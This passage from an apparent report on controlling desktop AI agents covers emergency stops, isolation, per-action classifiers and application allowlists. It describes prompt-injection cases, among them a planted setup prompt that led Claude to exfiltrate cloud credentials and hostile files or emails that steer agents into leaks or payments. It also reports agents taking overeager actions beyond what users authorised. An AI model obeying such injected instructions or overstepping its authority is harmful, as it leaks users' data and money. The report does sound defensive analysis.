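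Model requests need the same check because each one can produce more actions, costs money, and sends another screenshot to the provider. They are also easy to miss, since the harness may be waiting to retry a request to an overloaded provider when the user presses stop. It may then treat the stop as another failure to recover from, which Joshi lists as a way for a stop to go wrong.

When a stop arrives, the harness also has to withdraw any open approval prompts. Suppose the agent asks to use the tax program, and the user, alarmed by the request, presses stop without answering it. If the prompt stays on the screen and the user clicks Allow twenty minutes later to get rid of it, the harness carries out the step. Joshi includes this "late Allow" among his corner cases. A careful harness would also refuse any answer to a prompt it has already withdrawn.

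An emergency stop for a desktop agent must also release any mouse button or key the agent is holding down, which a stop for a program running text commands doesn't need to do. To drag an email into a folder, the harness presses the mouse button, moves the pointer and releases the button. If the stop comes before the release, the computer may behave as though somebody were still holding the button down, and the user's next mouse movement drags the email somewhere else. A held modifier key is worse, because with Command still down on a Mac, a user who types Q to begin a word may quit the program.

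If a stop arrives while the agent is dragging an email, the harness has to release every button and key it is holding, so "send no further input" is slightly too strict a rule for a stop. Releasing the mouse button completes the drag and drops the email on whatever is beneath it. In many programs the harness can cancel the drag first. Where it can't, it may have to drag the email back to where it started before letting go. This takes a fraction of a second longer, but it is better than accidentally putting a supplier's invoice in the bin.

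### Joshi's five rules for a stop

Joshi turns most of these requirements into rules that a developer can test, and he tags each one. "Tested" means that a test or live check of the rule in his own harness passed when he recorded the evidence. "Open" means that the question is unresolved or that he found the rule false there. The middle tag, "Believed", is for rules that he reasoned out, saw once or tested only in part, but none of the five stop rules has it.

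| After the harness accepts a stop | Evidence tag |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness sends no new request to the model | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request from that turn | Tested |
| Helper agents working for the same chat stop, and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true statements about what happened | Open |
| The program runs its end-of-session routines and exits with the stated code | Open |

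The word "accepts" in that table's heading is important because the rules don't limit the time between the user pressing stop and the harness registering it. A stop that takes three seconds to register would satisfy all five rules.

The rule about true statements affects what happens after a reset. Joshi describes a harness that closed an approval prompt because of a stop, then sent the model a message saying that the user had denied the request and that it shouldn't retry, although nobody had denied anything. In the invoice job, the agent might then treat the spreadsheet as forbidden by the user and look for another way to record the totals. Joshi's remedy is to use different messages for an action that nobody refused, one that never ran, and one that started but didn't finish.

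Both rules he tags Open failed in his own harness, where a command kept running after the stop. Under his checklist, an item fails if any tested part fails, so the harness doesn't meet the stop requirement.

The evidence behind the catalogue is thin. Joshi wrote the rules, built the Crewroom harness and marked the results, with no second rater. He tested the stop rules against scripted replies instead of a real model. He also borrowed some patterns from other harnesses, so the rules aren't independent of existing practice. "Tested" therefore means that his checks passed on his own software, and it doesn't show that Claude or Codex follows the same rule.

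Timing faults make even those passes uncertain. Joshi reports that one of his stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and that he never found the cause. He recommends repeating two delicate cases thirty times: a stop while an approval prompt is open, and a stop while one of the user's own add-on scripts is running slowly. Thirty independent runs have about a 96% chance of exposing a fault that appears in one run out of ten (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96), but only about a 26% chance of exposing one that appears in one run out of a hundred, so a stop can pass every run and still occasionally fail for a user.

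The five rules also don't cover mouse buttons or modifier keys. A developer who adapts them for a desktop agent should add a sixth rule that the agent must not hold down any button or key after a stop.

### How Claude and Codex stop

In the command-line version of Claude Code, pressing Esc in any window stops Claude's use of the computer. macOS shows a notice ending in "press Esc to stop" the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. Pressing Ctrl+C in the terminal also works. In both cases, Claude restores the windows it had hidden. The session keeps its lock on the computer, so a second Claude session can't take over the screen until the first one exits.

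Esc is easy to find, but it normally closes whatever dialog is in front. Anthropic's harness therefore consumes the key press, so other applications never receive it. If the user presses Esc while the mail program is asking whether to delete forty messages, the agent stops and the question stays on the screen. Anthropic's guide gives security as the reason, because a prompt injection then can't use the key to dismiss dialogs. The guide doesn't describe the attack, but text on the screen might urge the agent or the user to press Esc while a warning is open.

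Anthropic doesn't say what a second press of Esc does. Once the user has control again, the key may return to its normal function, in which case a second press would close the dialog that the first one left open. The agent would stay stopped, so the control would still be idempotent in the narrow sense, but a user who has heard that the key is safe to press repeatedly wouldn't expect it to close the dialog. To guard against this, the harness could keep intercepting Esc for a second or two after each stop.

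A global Esc makes sense when the agent has taken over the screen, since the user has little other use for the key. It works much less well when the agent runs in background windows. Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported the arrival of this mode for Claude on the Mac on September 3. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, generally waits if the user is typing, and asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. If Esc still stopped the agent from anywhere, a user who pressed it to close a menu in their own document would accidentally halt the invoice job, and the menu would stay open.

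Neither source explains how to stop Claude while it works in the background. According to Anthropic's help page, users can stop Claude "at any point", but the page doesn't name a key, and Android Authority doesn't cover stopping. The desktop app has a stop button, but a user who is busy in another program would first have to bring Claude's window forward to reach it. A separate key combination that people rarely press by accident would suit background work better. Users who prefer the older arrangement, in which Claude takes over the screen while it works, can change a setting to "Full control".

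OpenAI documents even less for Codex. Its guide says that users can stop the task or take over the computer at any time, and that they should cancel if Codex starts working in the wrong window. The guide doesn't name a stop key, although it recommends Codex for tasks that run in the background while the user works elsewhere.

One optional Codex feature, locked use, does have a proper latch. The feature lets Codex continue a task after the Mac's screen has locked, by briefly unlocking the Mac and covering the displays. If Codex detects anyone touching the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it manually. Any key works, and further presses have no effect. The reset requires the owner's usual unlock method, which an agent or a passer-by can't supply. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against somebody using the unlocked machine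 and doesn't say whether the task ends, but it is the best example of a latched control in either company's guides.

### Lessons from factory machines

Engineers settled many of these questions for machinery long before desktop agents existed. The international standard ISO 13850 covers the emergency-stop function, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, summarises them. The right-hand column below gives a rough desktop equivalent for each category, which isn't part of the standard.

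| Category | On a machine | On a desktop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once, with no control over how the machine comes to rest | Kill the harness |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Release held buttons and keys, then close the harness |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Stop acting, but keep the session open |

Anthropic's Esc looks most like category 2, because the session survives. IEC 60204-1 generally requires category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, but it allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards, provided that something monitors the machine to confirm that it stays still. The exception could reasonably apply to a desktop agent, since the harness must keep running long enough to release the mouse and restore hidden windows. The agent would then need similar monitoring, such as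 a separate check that it is sending no further clicks or keystrokes.

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within their authority as conditions change, stresses that the choice of category follows from a risk assessment and has no default. It also quotes ISO 13850's rule that an emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". A machine with an emergency stop button still needs a guard around its blade, and by the same reasoning, a software company shouldn't drop its approval prompts just because the user can press Esc.

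The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues adds that the stop must take priority over every other function and eliminate all threats from the parts the system controls. If only certain people may use the stop, the developer has to justify the restriction. Such a restriction matters in offices, where one person may see an agent go wrong under a colleague's account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that some business platforms offer only two options: stopping all agents or withdrawing the deployment. An employee might hesitate to do either because of one odd-looking email.

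The comparison does not extend to cutting the power. That works for many robot arms because the danger comes from movement, which needs power. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot whose operator station also has two arms. When the station's emergency stop cuts the power, mechanical brakes hold every joint in place, so the arms stay still.

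A walking robot has no such resting state. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell whose designers left the power on during an emergency stop because a two-legged robot falls over without it. They chose a controlled stop instead, though the paper's classification of that stop is tentative.

A desktop agent is more like the walking robot. Killing the harness halfway through a drag can leave the mouse button down, and killing it during a save can leave the file incomplete. A desktop has no equivalent of the brakes. The agent's effects are also in other programs and on other people's servers, so unplugging the computer won't bring back an email that has already been sent. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can create risks of its own, and ask developers to document that users have learned how to handle it.

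The NimbRo team fitted both the robot and the operator station with a software stop and a hardware stop. The software stop holds the arms in position and lets people push the robot out of the way. The hardware stop cuts the battery and shuts down everything, including the control computer. A desktop agent could copy this arrangement with a single key. The harness would have perhaps a second to release the mouse, withdraw its prompts and record the stop. If it hadn't confirmed all that by then, a separate process would kill it. Pressing the key again could skip the wait.

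## Two rival cases: a separate machine, or a check on every action

An application allowlist and an emergency stop both leave the agent on the user's own desktop, where the user's files and signed-in accounts are. The two main alternatives are isolation and action-level checks. Isolation moves the agent to a separate machine, account or session that holds only what the job needs. An action-level check leaves the agent where it is and adds a review of each proposed action before the harness carries it out.

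Either a separate machine or a check on every action could make an allowlist look unnecessary. Nobody has to forbid a tax program that isn't on the agent's machine, and it hardly matters which program receives a click if a reliable check covers every one.

### What a separate machine keeps out of reach

A virtual machine has its own operating system, files and running programs, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. A container is lighter because it shares the core of the real computer's operating system, but it has its own files. With a separate account, the agent is another user of the same computer, and the operating system keeps it out of other users' files.

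Isolation, such as running the agent in a virtual machine, limits what the agent can reach, whichever application it uses. Somebody decides which folders, network addresses, and passwords or login tokens the agent can access. An agent that finds an unexpected program in its virtual machine, or writes a new one, still has only those folders, addresses and logins. Unlike an application allowlist, isolation mostly doesn't depend on somebody knowing what each program can do.

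Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* documents such a design thoroughly, which Willison (2026) says is rare for sandboxing products. The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share, and the agent could see only that folder and Claude's own settings folder on the computer. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain. Cowork could make a shared folder read-only, or let the agent write to it but not delete anything.

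An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 is a good argument for isolation. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The defences around the model are meant to catch actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. An application list probably wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was using tools it already had. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have left it nothing to send, and a network limit would have blocked the transfer.

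Isolation also holds up better against repeated attacks, because a file left out of the virtual machine stays out however many times an attacker tries. By contrast, Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

Isolation also means fewer interruptions for the user. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox built from the operating system's controls, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. People read prompts less carefully when they see too many, so the remaining ones may well get more attention.

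### The agent as a second user of a Windows computer

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025, last updated in December) describes a preview in which each agent gets its own standard account and works in a separate Windows session, with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. Microsoft says this is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. A user who tries to shut down may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" because Windows treats the agent as another user.

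The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this applies to everyone who uses that computer. An agent can then request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the later preview builds, the user chooses for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked each time or never allow it. The choice appears to cover all six folders together, so a user who wants to share some invoices in Downloads would also share everything in Documents.

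By default, the agent can use any program installed for all users of the computer, which is nearly the reverse of an allowlist. To keep the agent out of a program, the owner has to install it only for particular users. If the user had installed the tax program for everyone, the agent could open it. Whether it found any tax records would depend on where the program saves them, which is often the Documents folder.

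A separate account also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the agent or the user did something. Microsoft states this as one of its goals, and it is difficult to achieve when an agent works in the user's own session under the user's name. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) also describes the agent's workspace as "built on recognized security boundaries" that the company will defend under its usual criteria for security fixes. That should mean Microsoft would treat a way across the boundary as a flaw to repair.

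### Cowork isolates code but clicks on the real desktop

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default instead of on the user's computer. Each session gets its own sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's network, and its outgoing traffic has to pass through a proxy that it can't reconfigure. The only login tokens inside it belong to that session and expire within hours. On the Pro and Max plans, local sessions remain only for tasks that users started on their computers before October 6, 2026, and their code still runs in a virtual machine.

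None of this isolation applies when Claude clicks on the user's real desktop, where Anthropic says there is no sandbox. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis of the earlier local version, quotes Anthropic's warning that computer use ran outside the virtual machine in that version too. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that isolation in the cloud version limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access a user has granted.

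In the invoice job, both can happen within a minute. If Claude writes a short program to add up the totals, the program runs in the sandbox and can do little harm, but if Claude then clicks Delete in the mail program, it deletes a message from the real mailbox. A user who has read that Claude works in an "isolated, temporary environment" could easily think the mailbox was safer than it is.

Even the original virtual machine didn't keep everything inside for long. The software that runs Claude's cycle of looking and acting originally ran there too, so Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that software out so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the fault when that happened. It also moved out local tool servers, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic says the first change had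 little effect on security because code still ran inside the virtual machine, which seems fair. But both changes moved something back to the real computer to make the product more useful, and screen control goes furthest in that direction.

### Testing a boundary before relying on it

A separate machine can still leak data through the connections it is allowed to make. Cowork's network filter had to let the agent contact Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the shared folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through that service to an attacker's account, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the leak by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and concluded that approving a destination means approving everything anyone can do there. It also noted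 that the hypervisor had been dependable and that the failure was in a component Anthropic had built itself.

Flaws of that kind are hard to foresee, but a simple test can show whether the intended limits are switched on. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Before the agent started, their system tested each sandbox by trying forbidden operations and some ways around the restrictions, and by confirming that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the system replaced the sandbox.

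Makers of desktop agents could test application lists the same way. Before a session, the harness could try a click in a harmless dummy program that isn't on the list and confirm that the click is blocked, then try one in a listed program and confirm that it goes through. This would catch an empty list that the software treats as permission for everything.

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks. Their strictest policy limited the network to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. About a third of the trials with complete records under this policy (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action, and roughly 90% of the blocked actions were network requests.

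That figure shows that agents often run into a boundary during normal work, without an attacker pushing them. It doesn't show that a third of the agents disobeyed, because nobody had told them about the limits, and some of the repeated requests may have come from ordinary software that retries automatically. The study didn't measure how often agents keep to a policy they know about.

The restrictions also lowered the agents' success rate on the 82 tasks that remained possible, from 72.5% to 65.1%. Nearly all the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution relied on something the policy had removed.

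| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Standard solution no longer works (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The agents seldom gave up early. Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how well they would stop an attack, and their agents wrote code instead of operating a desktop. Still, the pattern probably carries over to desktop agents. Isolation should hinder an agent little when a job is self-contained, and a lot when the usual way of doing it depends on something unavailable in isolation.

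### What isolation costs the invoice user

The usual way to do the invoice job is through the user's mailbox. A fresh virtual machine has no mail account or invoices, so the user has to supply them.

The safest way is to save the thirty invoices to a folder, share it with the agent as read-only, and give the agent a separate folder for the spreadsheet. The agent could still copy a total wrongly, and text in a hostile invoice could cause it to enter a false one. But it couldn't email anybody, delete a message or read the rest of the mailbox. Saving the files takes a few minutes, and for this job the setup is probably better protection than any application list.

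If the user instead signs in to the mailbox inside the virtual machine, the agent can do the whole job, but this also gives the agent access to the mailbox, so isolation protects the rest of the computer but not the mail. A connector gives the mailbox partial protection. Cowork keeps the connector's login token out of the cloud sandbox, so code running there can't copy it, but Claude can still read email through the connector, or send it if the user has allowed that.

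Defenders of application lists can reply that a lot of work worth delegating depends on more than files copied in advance. In the expense claim from OSWorld 2.0, for example, one email arrives halfway through the task, so the user couldn't export everything at the start. Each login the user copies to the separate machine makes it more useful, but also more like the desktop they were trying to protect. An application list restricts the desktop the user already has, which needs almost no setup.

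That reply works well for the expense claim but is weak for the invoices. Plenty of office work involves taking in files and producing one file, and that work needs little setup.

Isolation has two other drawbacks that matter more to employers. Companies' monitoring software can't track activity inside the virtual machine or a cloud session. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve later, but says these aren't the same as live monitoring. In a cloud session, any local file that Claude opens also goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, so an employer may prefer to run the agent on the laptop.

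### Checking the action instead of the application

The argument for checking every action is that most of the danger depends on what the agent does in a program, while an allowlist only controls which programs it can use. A good check would let the agent read all thirty messages but interrupt it when it tried to reply to one. It would also work in programs that the user has to allow because the job requires them.

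A check can use fixed rules, a second model or a person. Rules are fast and predictable. One rule in Cowork requires Claude to ask before permanently deleting a file, even if the user has chosen to skip all other approvals. Anthropic doesn't say whether this rule applies when Claude clicks Delete in a mail program, and it warns that screen control lacks the permission checks that Claude's other tools have. A second model, usually called a classifier or guardrail, can judge actions that no rule describes. A person can confirm steps with serious consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment, as long as the requests are few enough that the person keeps reading them.

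Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a coding assistant can combine all of these.

1. Rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about every other action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
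3. If the quick judgement is to block, the classifier considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning, and may clear it.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops Claude and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and everything Claude has read, so Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a file never reaches the classifier directly.

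It would be hard to do the same for a desktop agent. A typed command usually shows what it will do, but the coordinates of a click don't, so the classifier would need the screenshot, which would include any text an attacker has put on the screen. A harness could pass on only the button's name from the accessibility tree. That would help, but the application or web page supplies the name, so it isn't entirely trustworthy either.

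### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic measured both errors for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test | Quick judgement alone | With the second look |
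|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, to 17%. That figure is rough because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

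In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. This is an easy mistake to make because users often give vague instructions. For example, "sort out these invoices" leaves it unclear whether the agent may archive the emails afterwards.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up in a long task. If the classifier wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block in *n* actions is

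1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the 0.4% rate applied independently to each of the 482 tool calls that the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 averaged per task, a task of that length would have about an 86% chance of at least one wrongful block, and would average roughly two. With the quick judgement alone, the average would be about 41. It therefore matters that Claude can carry on after a block, because a false alarm then requires one more attempt instead of ending the whole job.

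But further attempts also help an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. If attempts are again treated as independent, a classifier that catches 83% of overeager actions has only a 57% chance of catching three in a row (0.83³ ≈ 0.57). The limit on repeated blocks is meant to stop an agent from trying until something gets through.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving each action. The tests cover coding sessions by its own employees, and it has released newer models since, so the current error rates may be different.

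### Results from desktop tasks

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether guardrails could spot a damaging way of doing an ordinary desktop job, first on single actions and then on whole tasks. The tests involved no attacker, and the user's request was always harmless.

Of the 324 proposed single actions, human annotators labelled 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action. Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right label 79.9% of the time, GPT 5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%.

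Gemini was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but only half of the 58 from tasks with a hidden hazard, a difference its average doesn't show. Its precision and F1 score for the unsafe label (0.84 and 0.76) imply that it recognised about 69% of the unsafe actions. It would also have blocked any unsafe actions it mislabelled as unrelated, so it would have let through somewhat less than the remaining 31%.

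To create the whole tasks, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 tasks from the original OSWorld that their agent could already complete and turned them into 45 tasks with an added hazard. They kept the user's instructions but changed the computer's setup so that an easy way to finish would do damage, while a safe way remained. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites. Deleting everything would satisfy the request but also erase records the user never asked the agent to touch.

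Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks once by itself and once with Gemini 3 Pro Preview checking each action. If Gemini rejected three proposed actions in a row at the same point, the run ended.

| Outcome of the 45 tasks | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Halted after repeated blocks | Not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

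The guardrail turned one damaging run into a safe one and halted another. It also halted a run that had been safe without it. With so few changes, the small improvement could easily be chance.

The guardrail did fairly well on single actions, but it changed the outcome of only two of the 17 damaging runs. If it had stopped those runs at the rate at which it recognised unsafe actions, it would have stopped about 12. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognise. A second model adds much less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. All of the models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do considerably better, but a newer guardrail could still miss the same hazards as a newer agent.

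Checks have looked more useful against deliberate attacks. In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that monitors the operating system while an agent works, because one tool call can start several programs that never appear in the agent's own record. When it detects a sensitive operation, such as a file change or a network connection, it suspends the operation until fixed rules and a language model have reviewed it. It saves earlier verdicts for reuse, because a slow review could make the agent's tools time out.

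Hu and colleagues tried 60 attack scenarios on four leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, and AgentSentinel's average rate of successful defence was 79.6%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, and they aren't directly comparable with OSGuard's. One likely reason for the gap is that an attack often involves something odd, such as an invoice task that suddenly needs a password file, whereas deleting browser history looks normal in a task about deleting browser history.

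Supporters of application lists can point out that a list doesn't have this kind of error once the harness has correctly identified the program, and that it leaves a classifier fewer actions to judge. Both points support using a list alongside action-level checks, not in place of them.

### The thirty invoices under each approach

Here is how each approach would handle four problems in the invoice job. The separate machine contains only the saved invoices and a folder for the spreadsheet, and the action-level check uses a classifier that prompts the user before any message is sent.

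| What the agent tries to do | Application list | Separate machine | Action-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a wrong total | Allows it | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| Read the rest of the mailbox because an email told it to | Allows it | No mailbox to read | Blocks it if the classifier recognises the problem |
| Reply to a supplier | Allows it, unless the mail program's access tier rules out typing | No account to send from | Asks the user |
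| Open the tax program | Refuses | Program isn't there | Blocks it if the classifier recognises it as unrelated |

If the user can save the invoices to a folder, the separate machine is the best choice. If new invoices keep arriving and the agent needs the live mailbox, an application list can keep it out of the tax program, and a confirmation before each outgoing message guards against one of the worst things it could do with the mail. The user would still have to check the totals against the invoices, because none of these three measures would catch a wrong number entered in the right cell.

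## Does the boundary of an application match the boundary of the harm?

An application allowlist keeps the agent in the invoice job out of the tax program but lets it open, move and delete every message in the mailbox. Critics of allowlists see a basic mismatch between the programs a list restricts and the harms people worry about, such as losing messages, leaking files or paying the wrong person. They add that programs constantly open, change and send things outside their own windows. Supporters accept most of this but think the boundaries of programs and harms are close enough for a list to prevent a lot of damage.

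An allowlist's indirect reach is everything an agent could affect through the programs on the list, including things that aren't on it. Working this out helps compare the boundary of an application with the boundary of the harm.

### Working out the reach of a two-program list

The notation *x* → *y* means that *x* can open *y*, change it or send something to it, where *x* and *y* may each be a program, a file, an online account or a person. The indirect reach of a list *A*, written *R*(*A*), is the smallest set that contains all of *A* and also contains *y* whenever it contains *x* and *x* → *y*. One can find it by starting with the programs on the list and repeatedly adding everything that members of the set can open, change or send something to, until a round adds nothing new.

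If the agent can act only through the screen and the harness enforces the allowlist correctly, the list limits damage to what the agent can affect through the allowed applications, *R*(*A*), not to the applications themselves, *A*.

Take a simplified version of the invoice user's computer, where *A* contains the mail program and the spreadsheet program. The mail program can change the mailbox, send messages to other people, save attachments in the Downloads folder and open links in the browser. The spreadsheet program can change the user's spreadsheets. The next round adds websites, because the browser can load pages on which the user is signed in. So

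*R*(*A*) = {mail program, spreadsheet program, mailbox, correspondents, Downloads folder, spreadsheets, browser, websites}

The user approved two programs, but the agent's reach includes eight things. The count has to stop at websites and other people, because following the chain further would soon include almost everything. The agent still can't reach the tax program or the family photos.

Adding a third program to the list, a file manager such as Finder on a Mac or File Explorer on Windows, extends the agent's reach to almost the whole computer. Through it, the agent can change or delete nearly all of the user's files, including photos and tax records, and open nearly any program, including the tax program. The harness would still block a click in the tax program's window, but the agent could use the file manager to put the tax records in the bin.

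Leaks are a worse problem from the start, because the arrows don't include reading. A mail program can usually attach any file the user can open, so even with the two-program list, the agent might be able to email a photo that it couldn't delete.

| Item | With mail and spreadsheet | With a file manager as well |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the mailbox | Read, delete, send | Read, delete, send |
| Family photos | Send as attachments | Send, change, delete |
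| Tax records | Send as attachments | Send, change, delete |
| Tax program | Out of reach | Open it, but not click in it |
| Browser | Open a page, but not click in it | Open a page, but not click in it |

*R*(*A*) describes what is possible without showing how likely it is. Opening a web page and deleting a folder each count as one arrow, although most people would mind the deletion much more.

### Harm inside an approved program

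The most direct way for an agent to cause damage involves only one program. For example, it can delete or send the wrong message in the mail program.

A small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows why this is hard to fix by tightening a policy. It used two existing tools for restricting agents, SafeAgents and OpenShell, and attacks that sent data out through a channel the policy permitted. Under each of the two SafeAgents settings, both attacks leaked data and both harmless uploads succeeded. OpenShell's stricter policy cut off the network, so no data leaked, but both harmless uploads failed. Two runs of each kind are enough to illustrate the problem but too few to measure how often it occurs. The invoice user would face the same choice, because blocking the mail program would protect the mailbox but also stop the job.

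Even a single window can contain both safe and unsafe places to click. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, point out that a click might land on a program's own toolbar or on a button that an attacker controls. In a mail program, the toolbar comes from the software's developer and the text of a message from its sender. An allowlist treats a click on either one as a click in the mail program.

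Seip and colleagues therefore draw the boundary around regions of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, uses two models. The first plans the actions and starts with the whole screen hidden. Fixed rules, based on the accessibility tree, then uncover the parts that only the program's or website's operator controls. The second model receives the full screen but can't act, and the planning model can query it for a particular kind of answer, such as a web address. The harness blocks clicks and typing in the untrusted regions.

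The planner sometimes needs information from those regions. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Before the planner can use the name, SA-CUA must derive the expected answer from trusted sources, without looking at the post, and check that the name matches it. An attacker can make that check fail but can't get a name of their choosing through it.

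This would only partly suit the invoice job. SA-CUA can show the planner a price that appears by itself on the screen, because a price can't contain an instruction, but a supplier can still put the wrong price on an invoice.

### When one program acts on another

An approved program can affect an unapproved one. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and the link might open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Putting Chrome on the blocklist doesn't rule this out either, since Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a denied application through an allowed one.

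A page that opens by itself is often harmless, but some links take effect as soon as they open, such as one that unsubscribes the user from a mailing list.

The same limit applies to agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to automate work on Windows computers. Microsoft announced an allowlist that would define "exactly which websites and applications" an agent may operate on. Microsoft's preview documentation, *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, explains that the list stops the agent from acting in other programs and sites but not from opening them. With only Microsoft Edge and microsoft.com on the list, the agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing fails.

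"Operate on" is therefore accurate, but a customer could easily think it means the agent can't open anything else. Microsoft recommends further limits outside the agent, such as Windows' application control, which restricts which programs can run on the computer. That would stop an unlisted program from opening, no matter which program tried to open it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the general form of this problem through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own folder, which held its statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating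 system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

The compiler's code was correct. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. He therefore calls it a confused deputy.

Anthropic's mail link meets all four conditions that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives for a confused deputy: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result.

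1. The agent doesn't have permission to use Chrome.
2. The mail program can open Chrome.
3. The agent clicks a link in the mail program.
4. The mail program opens Chrome as a result.

The harness checks the third step and allows it because the mail program is on the allowlist. The harness is not involved in the fourth step, which takes place between the mail program and the operating system.

The agent can be a confused deputy, acting for whoever wrote an email it reads. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that these agents inherit the user's privileges. For example, a supplier can't read the user's other mail, but could send instructions to the agent, which can.

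*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a longer chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

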